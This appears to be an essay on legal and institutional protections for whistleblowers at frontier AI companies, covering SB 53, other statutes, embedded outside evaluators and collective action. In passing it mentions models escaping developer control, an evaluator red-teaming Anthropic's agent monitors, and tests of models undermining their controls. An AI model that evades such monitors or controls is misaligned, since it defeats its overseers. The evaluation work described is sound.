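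A covered employee can make two kinds of protected report. One concerns a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

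- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user

This leaves out some very serious dangers. LawAI, writing about an earlier draft, gave the example of a hypothetical model that provides extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. The final text lowered the threshold from 100 casualties to 50 but still does not list conventional explosives.

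The Act also protects reports that the developer has violated it, for example by not following its published framework. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, omits this route and describes SB 53 as protecting only people who report catastrophic risks. Reporting a violation may be the more useful route for junior staff, because an employee who reports a skipped test needs to know what the framework requires and what the team did, while one who reports a catastrophic risk has to judge whether more than 50 people could be killed or injured.

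SB 53 also helps employees outside the narrow definition, because it expressly preserves their right to report violations of the Act under section 1102.5. That older law therefore protects the product engineer who learns of the skipped test. Before 2026, an employee who reported that a company had ignored its own safety framework might have had no law to cite. In California, that is now much less of a problem at the largest companies, provided the framework clearly requires the step they skipped.

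That condition gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that a law protecting only reports of broken company policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. SB 53 reduces this problem by also protecting reports of danger, but it sets the threshold for those reports so high that protection still depends heavily on the framework's wording.

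SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. According to the text on FindLaw, the company must update the employee who reported every month on the investigation and on what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone accused in the report. For covered employees, the law goes further than OpenAI's policy, which sets no deadlines for safety concerns and gives staff no direct route to the board.

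The company must also tell covered employees about these rights, through permanent workplace notices or a yearly written notice that they acknowledge. It may not use a contract to stop them from making protected reports. The burden of proof is the same as in Lawson's case.

Covered employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside safety researchers are not on the list.

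Bloomberg Government's two lawyers also criticise SB 53 for not explicitly letting whistleblowers recover financial losses or compensation for distress. This omission matters little to someone who reports a violation of the Act, because they can also sue under section 1102.5 and combine the remedies from both laws. It matters more to a tester who reports a catastrophic danger when the company has broken no rule. That person can ask for legal fees and a court order, but would have to persuade a judge that the law allows damages too.

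### Who is still left out

Contractors' rights in California depend on how they are employed. Under Section 1102.5, a business that gets its workers from a labour supplier counts as an employer, so someone on an agency's payroll may have a claim against the AI company where they work. A self-employed consultant is not an employee, so generally has no claim under either statute.

The lack of protection for outside evaluators is another gap. Gitau and colleagues point out that a researcher at an independent testing organisation could discover that a laboratory had reported its results selectively. If the laboratory responded by cutting off the researcher's access, a law that covers only employees would not protect the researcher, whom the laboratory does not employ.

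The largest group without protection is staff whose concerns involve neither a broken law nor a catastrophe. If a chatbot harms teenagers' mental health in a way that no statute forbids, a California employee who reports it can rely only on the company's policy. The same employee might be better protected in New York or Illinois.

### Other laws in December 2026

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Who can claim | Does it protect a report of danger if no law was broken? |
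|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | In force | Employees, including some agency staff | No |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| New York, general whistleblower law | In force | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
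| Illinois, general whistleblower law | In force | Employees | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, trainees, applicants and former staff | No, in general |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) | A bill | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Yes, with a condition attached |

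New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower provision, but the state's general whistleblower law still applies. The Act will widen that law's use by creating new duties whose breach an employee can report.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. Employees there can rely on the state's existing Whistleblower Act, which protects those who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". LawAI contrasts this with the much narrower wording of SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the Whistleblower Act has no 50-person threshold and does not list the ways in which the harm must happen.

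The European Union applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers unpaid trainees and people who work for subcontractors, which makes it one of the broadest laws for workers with little power. Once a person shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it had another justification. The person doesn't first need evidence that the report contributed to the decision, although California requires such evidence outside the 90-day period. The EU's AI Office has opened its own channel for reports, which Gitau and colleagues call the first in the world to specialise in AI. But member states' national laws provide the protection against dismissal, so the directive does little for someone whose job is in San Francisco.

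The main federal proposal in the United States has made little progress. A bipartisan group of senators introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records no committee activity since. A selective tracker of federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026), last updated in August, lists only one enacted law, which concerns intimate images. If the whistleblower bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to introduce it again.

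The bill would offer workers more than California law does in some respects. It would cover independent contractors, double back pay, and give people at least six years to bring a claim in most cases. It would also prevent companies from using confidentiality agreements against people who make protected disclosures. An employee could report to any member of Congress.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find several weaknesses. The bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, so a worker may have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company dealt with it badly. A company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. The bill also protects reports of breaches of federal law but not state law. Since the new duties on frontier developers come mostly from the states, a researcher who reports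 a breach of SB 53 might have no federal protection unless the report also revealed a danger.

A broader House proposal could weaken existing protections for employees as well as add new ones. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, includes a section against retaliation. But it would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If that suspended a company's duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework, an employee who reported a skipped test might no longer be reporting a breach of law, in which case section 1102.5 would not apply. The effect would depend on the final wording.

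### How often claims succeed

The closest precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron's accounting scandal. It protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against investors. Moberly writes in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* that advocates and academics highly praised the act because it seemed to offer the broadest protection then available to private-sector whistleblowers. The act's rules on the burden of proof are nearly identical to California's.

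Whistleblowers rarely won. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years and found that only 3.6% of whistleblowers won at the first stage, an investigation by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and 6.5% won on appeal. From 2002 to May 2011, OSHA upheld 21 complaints and dismissed 1,211, a success rate of 1.7%, according to data obtained by the Center for Public Integrity (2011).

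People with good claims probably did better than the 98% failure rate suggests, because companies have a reason to settle the strongest cases and a settlement doesn't count as a win. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, reports that 470 cases in Moberly's sample were filed between 2002 and 2005 and that 361 of them reached a decision. The other 109 must include settlements, although some people will also have given up. Some of the dismissed claims were probably weak, since anyone who loses a job has a reason to file one.

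But Moberly also found that officials interpreted the law strictly. Two senators who had written the whistleblower provision complained that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Gitau and colleagues recount that the department dismissed many of them because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. It therefore took 12 years to establish that some of these workers were protected. SB 53's phrase "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" could lead to similar disputes, and the first junior employees to rely on it will have to find out what it means through their own cases.

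OSHA's newer statistics give a fairer picture because they count settlements as well as upheld complaints as positive outcomes. They also show how seldom people use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, even though it covers every listed company in the country. OSHA completed 163 Sarbanes-Oxley cases in the 2018 financial year and 114 in 2023, while its total for all whistleblower laws rose from 2,924 to 3,649.

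The Sarbanes-Oxley record is a warning to AI workers that a favourable burden of proof doesn't guarantee a favourable decision. It is a weaker guide to how often Californians would win, since they can take a section 1102.5 claim straight to court, where a jury may see a case differently from an OSHA investigator. No comparable success rate exists for AI employees under SB 53, which has been in force for less than a year.

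### Delay, cost, arbitration and visas

PPG dismissed Lawson in 2017, but he did not learn which legal test applied to his case until 2022, and the case then had to go back to the federal courts. OSHA can be just as slow. It took almost four years to investigate a retaliation complaint by John Barnett, who had raised safety concerns at Boeing, and another three passed before lawyers took his sworn testimony. Whistleblowing International Network recommends letting AI whistleblowers move their cases to a federal court if the Department of Labor has not decided them within 180 days.

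OSHA may also lose staff. JD Supra describes a government proposal for the 2027 financial year that would leave the agency with 76 whistleblower staff, about two-thirds of the current number, to handle complaints under the general workplace safety law. Those complaints make up most of its caseload, so the cut would not necessarily slow them down. Complaints under other laws would still need experienced investigators somewhere, and S.1792 would add more such complaints.

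A court order that keeps the person in their job during the case would make delay much less harmful. SB 53 lets a covered employee ask for one if there is reasonable cause to believe the company has retaliated. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other employees, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. The company can still dismiss the person for unrelated conduct, so a worker accused of mishandling documents may first have to persuade the judge that the accusation is connected to the report. S.1792 has no such provision, and Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add one.

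For a visa holder, an early order may be the only remedy that arrives in time. Someone with 60 days to find a new employer or leave the country can't wait four years for reinstatement. S.1792 bans many kinds of retaliation but doesn't deal with immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose that a worker who can credibly show that retaliation has put their visa at risk should get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. The worker would not have to win the complaint first. The requirement for documentary evidence of the report and of the employer's response would deter some people facing an ordinary dismissal from filing complaints to extend their stay.

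Junior staff also have a harder time finding a lawyer, because many employment lawyers work for a share of the award, and lower pay usually means a smaller award. A third of the $20,000 that an intern might have lost in wages will attract fewer lawyers than a third of $600,000. Courts can narrow this gap by making an employer who loses pay the worker's legal fees, but that comes long after the lawyer has to decide whether to take the case. A lawyer who doubts that the intern will win still risks working for nothing.

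Many employment contracts also require workers to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before someone other than a judge. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, which may suit a junior employee who mainly wants compensation. But decisions are hard to appeal, and hearings are usually confidential, so a company can lose several similar cases without its other employees finding out. S.1792 would stop companies from enforcing arbitration clauses signed before the dispute arose. The retaliation section of SB 53 does not mention arbitration.

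### When judges trust the company's procedures

A raising-concerns policy can affect a lawsuit even if the worker can't enforce it. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the existence of procedures such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance systems, without examining whether they worked. Judges were most likely to do this when the person suing had little power, and when the legal question depended on something nobody could observe directly, such as motive.

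Both conditions would often hold for a junior employee at an AI company who claims retaliation. A judge who sees a 13-page policy, an anonymous hotline and a record of a completed investigation may assume that the company is fair to people who report problems. If so, the policy has made the worker's position worse. The study covers discrimination cases more than 25 years old, and its method can't show how many of the judges reached the wrong result. Some of the procedures the judges trusted may have worked well.

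California's test should leave less room for this kind of deference. The court must decide whether the report contributed to this particular decision, and a good policy is weak evidence on that point. If the report did contribute, the company has to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway, and having a hotline doesn't prove that.

Clear procedures can also help workers in court. A dated report to Compliance proves what the person said and when, and an acknowledgement proves that the company received it. A junior employee who raised the same concern over lunch would have only their own word. SB 53's monthly updates will create more written records. If a company promises in its policy that someone without a conflict of interest will investigate, then gives the job to the accused manager's deputy, the worker can use that as evidence.

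Procedures helped both sides in Lawson's case. His hotline complaints led to an investigation, and even the judge who ruled against him accepted that his efforts to stop the scheme were enough for an initial case of retaliation. But PPG also had a formal system for rating his work and a written improvement plan, which it used to justify dismissing him. A court that looked only at whether PPG had followed its performance procedure would have missed that the supervisor he had complained about helped produce the ratings.

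Workers benefit from the records only if they can get them. The hypothetical researcher forwarded the log to herself because she feared losing access to it, which gave the company its best argument against her claim. Once a lawsuit begins, a court can order the company to hand over relevant documents, including records of how it treated others who forwarded files. Until then, she can safely keep her own notes of dates, names and where each document is stored, as long as the notes contain nothing confidential.

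## Protection that does not depend on the employer

PPG investigated Lawson's complaints and then left him working for the supervisor he had complained about. Under a raising-concerns policy, the employer makes decisions like this. Other arrangements give some of that power to someone else, such as a government agency, an outside assessor, a lawyer or a large group of colleagues.

### An agency that cannot punish anyone

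In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake in the same place. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which has no power to punish them, run the scheme instead. The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

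For example, a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude sends NASA an account, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. Expert analysts read the account and may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, and keeps no record of the name. It removes other identifying details before adding the account to a public database. It can also alert the FAA or an airline to a hazard without revealing who reported it.

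The stamped strip also gives the pilot limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they sent the report within ten days and have had no other violation in the past five years. The violation must also have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. NASA does not protect the identity of people who report crimes or accidents, and passes those reports to the authorities.

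The scheme lowers the chance of identification, the first factor in the cost formula. It also removes punishment for the reporter's own mistake, which the formula left out. That could matter at AI companies too, since a tester who skipped a required check may be the only person who knows. Beri and Baker found that 20–33% of the 30 well-known whistleblowers they studied had taken part in the wrongdoing they reported.

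NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity, and the number of reports suggests that aviation workers trust it. Neither fact shows how often reporters face retaliation. The immunity binds only the FAA, so an airline that learns of the mistake from its own flight data can still discipline the pilot. An airline that guesses who reported a maintenance problem can give that person worse shifts. For protection against retaliation by employers, aviation workers have to rely on a separate law, and claims under it can take as long as John Barnett's against Boeing.

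Anonymity would also be harder to preserve in AI, because perhaps five people have seen a particular test result, whereas thousands of crews fly the same type of aircraft. If a manager picks one of the five at random to punish, the reporter's chance of being picked is 20%, and their expected cost in the earlier example falls from $36,000 to $9,000. But the other four now each face the same expected cost, so the total is $45,000, which is what the reporter alone would have faced if the manager had known their name. Removing the name reduces the total expected cost only if managers are less willing to punish someone on a guess.

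An agency overseeing AI could better conceal who reported a concern by waiting to act until it had similar reports from several companies, as long as the danger allowed a delay. It could also ask every developer the same question, so that no company could tell whether one of its own staff had prompted it.

### Guardians in English hospitals

England's health service instead put someone inside each organisation for staff to take concerns to. After a scandal over poor care at Stafford Hospital, where staff had struggled to make themselves heard, a 2015 review by the barrister Robert Francis recommended that every hospital trust appoint a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian. A guardian listens to staff in confidence, passes the concern to someone who can act on it, and asks later what happened. Guardians don't usually investigate concerns themselves.

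A guardian can lower the chance of retaliation by watching for it. They can also make it more likely that someone hears the concern, because a student nurse no longer has to confront a consultant alone. But the hospital appoints and pays the guardian, so the arrangement is weakest when the complaint is about the hospital's leaders.

Guardians handled about 7,000 cases in the year to March 2018 and more than 32,000 in the year to March 2024. In the later year, about one case in ten was anonymous and about a fifth involved patient safety. Many of the rest were about colleagues' behaviour.

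In about 4% of those cases, or roughly 1,300, the person said they had suffered for speaking up. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 49% in ECI's survey of American employees, because the two measure different things. Guardians record what people tell them while a case is open, so they can miss a poor review six months later. Someone who no longer trusts the guardian won't come back to report it either. ECI asked about all reports of misconduct, most of which never involved a guardian.

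Staff confidence has barely changed while the number of cases has grown. In the health service's 2024 staff survey, about 62% of staff felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, and only about half were confident that their organisation would deal with it. Both figures were about the same in 2021. Guardians may have stopped confidence from falling during hard years for the service, but the survey can't show that.

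In July 2025, the government said it would close the National Guardian's Office, which trains and supports the guardians, as part of a plan to reduce the number of patient safety bodies. Hospitals would keep their own guardians, but a guardian in dispute with a chief executive would have one fewer place to turn outside the hospital.

An AI company could copy the role cheaply, and a junior researcher might find a guardian easier to approach than Compliance. To avoid the hospitals' weakness, the board or an outside body would have to appoint the guardian, and the chief executive would need to have no say in their pay or dismissal.

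### Assessors inside AI companies

Since autumn 2026, a few AI companies, starting with Anthropic, have given outside evaluators desks in their offices. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team has six members, who can publish their conclusions without a company veto. However, Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

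OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which measure behaviour such as deception.

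Assessors can help a worried employee without speaking to them. If an assessor sees from the company's records that a test is missing, no employee has to report it. In a trial in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this uncovered several previously unknown weaknesses, and that Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours. An Anthropic employee who had noticed the same flaw would not have had to take the personal risk of reporting it.

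It is much less clear that staff can safely bring concerns to assessors. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An intern without this approval could therefore reveal themselves to the company just by asking for a meeting, and would have been better off using the anonymous hotline.

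OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. But if Apollo asked to add one junior tester to the list, the company would know whom Apollo wanted to hear from. Approving whole teams at once would be safer. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

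Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but concludes that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September. The rule stops rumours from being published as findings, but it also means that when a junior employee raises a concern, the company they are worried about may be asked to confirm what they said.

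More usefully for staff, Transluce can take disagreements about its access or about redactions directly to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings. OpenAI's policy doesn't give employees a direct route to the committee. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which makes it easier to deliver bad news. However, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses internally.

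Assessors may also be unable to show the public why they reached a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about this, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the material was commercially sensitive and that the committee could not have it. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

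The scope of the work can also shrink. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. If Meinke is right, most of OpenAI's staff work on things that Apollo has no mandate to examine. Apollo could at least complain publicly, which would have been riskier for a dissatisfied employee.

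### What the September proposal would add

Charnock and colleagues published their paper before either company's autumn programme began. They recommend that assessors stay permanently, have the same access as senior safety staff, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. For serious findings, they propose three steps:

1. The assessor reports to a named senior employee responsible for safety, who has to oversee the company's response.
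2. If the problem is especially serious or stays unresolved, it goes to the board or another oversight body.
3. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, it goes to a government body, under conditions that the company and the assessor have agreed in advance.

The paper's example for the first step is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties have included approving decisions to release models. Charnock and colleagues recognise that such a person may have reasons to play down a difficult finding, so they want the second step. They also concede that companies may not accept the third step while the arrangement is voluntary.

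They want individual assessors to be able to report serious dangers to the authorities without retaliation from the AI company or their own organisation. Protection from their own organisation matters because an evaluation group that depends on a company for access has a motive to restrain an employee who might upset the company.

The proposal protects assessors, but the employees who talk to them are in a weaker position. California's section 1102.5 probably does not protect reports made to a visiting assessor. Charnock and colleagues expect that staff may tell assessors about worries they have never raised with management, but discuss this mainly as a risk to the company's confidential information. They also warn that staff may censor themselves in front of assessors or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

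The access agreement could let any worker, including a contractor, speak to an assessor in confidence. It could forbid the company from asking who had done so and extend the company's ban on retaliation to those conversations. Assessors could also use a questionnaire like the detailed one METR sent to four companies about their models and how they monitor them. If every member of a team had to answer such questions, and the answers went straight to the assessor, nobody would stand out by replying.

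### Acting together

Colleagues can also protect each other by raising a concern as a group. Suppose a company is willing to dismiss three signers of a critical letter, chosen at random. Each signer's chance of dismissal is 30% if ten people sign and 1% if 300 do. For someone who would lose $150,000 if dismissed, the expected cost of signing by name falls from $45,000 to $1,500.

However, companies may not choose at random. Someone has to write the letter and ask the first colleagues to sign, and a company that wants to discourage the next letter will look for that person. In 2018, about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Two of the organisers said Google later retaliated against them, which Google denied. Junior staff are therefore much safer as the 250th signatory than as the first. A trusted outsider could help by collecting names in confidence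 and releasing the letter only once it had, say, 200.

*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021) examines 25 collective actions over AI that the press reported between 2010 and 2020. Ten were protests against particular contracts. In the best known, in 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on analysing drone footage for the US military. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of principles for its AI work.

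Workers can also get a complaint taken seriously by making it together. British Uber drivers had individually told the company that its software was dismissing people unfairly, but Uber had not accepted that there was a problem. In 2020 they went to court in the Netherlands with more than a thousand cases, which let them point to a pattern instead of each disputing only the decision about them.

The study can't be used to estimate how often participants suffer, because it relies mostly on English-language news reports and so misses petitions that stayed inside a company and groups that gave up after a warning. More recent events show that participants can lose their jobs. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. The organisers said that some of them had only been watching, while Google said that all had taken part in disruption.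 Occupying an office is much more disruptive than signing a letter, but a new employee may not be sure which actions their company will tolerate.

The people who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by name seem to have done well. According to AIWI, Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. That is some evidence against an industry blacklist. But all of them had skills that rival companies wanted, and the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

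American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even if they have no union. A joint complaint that managers punish people who raise concerns has a good chance of being protected. Protection is less certain for a joint complaint about a dangerous model, because it concerns the product. The law does not cover independent contractors or supervisors.

A union can go further if it wins a contract that requires a good reason for every dismissal and lets workers challenge their dismissal with a representative present. This would make retaliation less likely and a remedy more likely, for a first-year engineer as much as for a famous researcher. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, admits contractors and temporary staff at Google's parent company. But it is a minority union, so it can't make the company negotiate a contract for the whole workforce.

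Collective action works best for concerns that many people share. If only five people know that a team skipped a test, a petition about that test makes them the obvious suspects. Three hundred people could instead ask the company to show all staff the results of every required test before a launch. That would expose the skipped test without the signatures revealing who already knew about it.

### Legal advice and money to live on

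An independent lawyer can tell an employee what the law protects before they do anything irreversible, such as forwarding a test log to a private account. The conversation is confidential, and the lawyer acts for the employee, while the company's lawyers act for the company. Good advice can reduce every factor in the cost formula, including the chance of identification, because a lawyer can send a report without naming the client.

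Free legal help tends to go to cases that are already famous. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, helped the signatories of the 2024 letter for free. AIWI says that Lessig first approached Daniel Kokotajlo after the press had reported on OpenAI's exit agreements. An intern whose case nobody has written about has to look for a lawyer, usually without knowing which kind they need.

Support funds can help people between losing a salary and winning compensation. No charity could have replaced the nearly $2 million in shares that Kokotajlo risked. For a junior employee, $30,000 might cover several months' rent and an immigration lawyer, and could determine whether they can afford to pursue a claim. A fund can do little about a lost reference or an expired visa. Nobody seems to have measured whether people with such support fare better than those without it.

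Beri and Baker suggest that officials could grant international whistleblowers an S visa, which the United States gives to some people who help with investigations. Their right to stay would then no longer depend on their employer. But the visa is mainly for criminal and terrorism cases, and the law allows only about 250 a year, so AI workers could not count on it unless the rules changed.

### Paying people who report

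The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can pay people 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information if those penalties exceed $1 million. Between 2010 and 2023 the programme brought in more than $4 billion in penalties. Beri and Baker recommend similar rewards in the AI industry.

A reward gives employees a possible gain to weigh against the retaliation they expect, but it does not prevent that retaliation. There is good evidence that rewards lead to more reports. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied large American frauds. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but the gap is large.

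The same study shows that money does little to change what happens at work. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said that their employer had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. That figure comes from major scandals, so it is weak evidence about ordinary reports.

Most people who report get no reward. In its 2024 fiscal year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and rewarded 47 people. Awards often take years.

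Fines under AI laws also leave less money for rewards. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation and offers no reward for reporting. Suppose it paid 20% of the fine, and an employee thought a report had a 10% chance of leading to the maximum fine. The reward would then be worth $20,000 on average, against an expected cost of $36,000. An employee with savings might still report to get the problem fixed, but one without savings would be risking a salary for a small chance of a reward.

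Most whistleblowers act mainly for reasons other than money. Beri and Baker found signs of a moral motive in at least 87% of their cases and a financial one in 27%, although rewards were rarely available. They also cite a study of people who reported drug companies under a law that pays whistleblowers 15–25% of the money recovered. Those whistleblowers' leading motives were still integrity, justice and altruism. For junior staff who already want to report, a guaranteed small payment soon after a dismissal would probably be more useful than a slim chance of a large one.

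### Secrets, weak complaints and trust

AI companies' strongest objection to outside channels is that secrets could leak through them. Assessors may overhear conversations unrelated to their work, and a leaked training method can't be made secret again. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, activity logs, limits on what assessors can take off the premises, and a waiting period before assessors can join a competitor. They argue that with strong enough restrictions, assessors could in some ways be a smaller risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

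These controls work better for assessors in an office than for a petition or a tip to an agency. An agency can reduce the risk by first asking for a description of the problem and requesting documents only if it needs them. In many cases a description is enough, and one such as "The company did not run the test its framework requires" contains nothing a competitor could copy.

Outside channels can also attract weak complaints, and rewards may make this worse. Suppose an office receives 1,000 tips a year, 50 of them serious, and has the staff to read 600. If it picks at random, it will read about 30 of the serious ones. A new reward then doubles the tips to 2,000 but raises the serious ones only to 70. The office still reads 600, so it now finds only about 21 serious tips, even though more people have taken the risk of reporting.

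The office needs enough staff to read the tips, and hiring them is one of Beri and Baker's main recommendations. They also want the office to advise people who aren't sure whether what they have seen breaks a rule. That would prevent some weak complaints and would help junior staff most, since they often have nobody to ask. Some of the volume is also easy to handle, as when two people send thousands of tips each.

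The objection about trust is harder to answer. Managers who think any colleague might be talking to an assessor may put less in writing and invite fewer people to meetings, and junior staff would probably be the first left out. Employees might also report a problem outside the company when their own team could have fixed it quickly.

Most people who receive SEC awards reported their concern within their own organisation first, and the SEC's rules encourage this. If someone reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats them as if they had come to it on the day of the internal report, so they keep their priority over anyone who reports to the SEC in the meantime. An AI scheme could copy the rule but would need a much shorter deadline, because a company can test, approve and release a model in less than 120 days.
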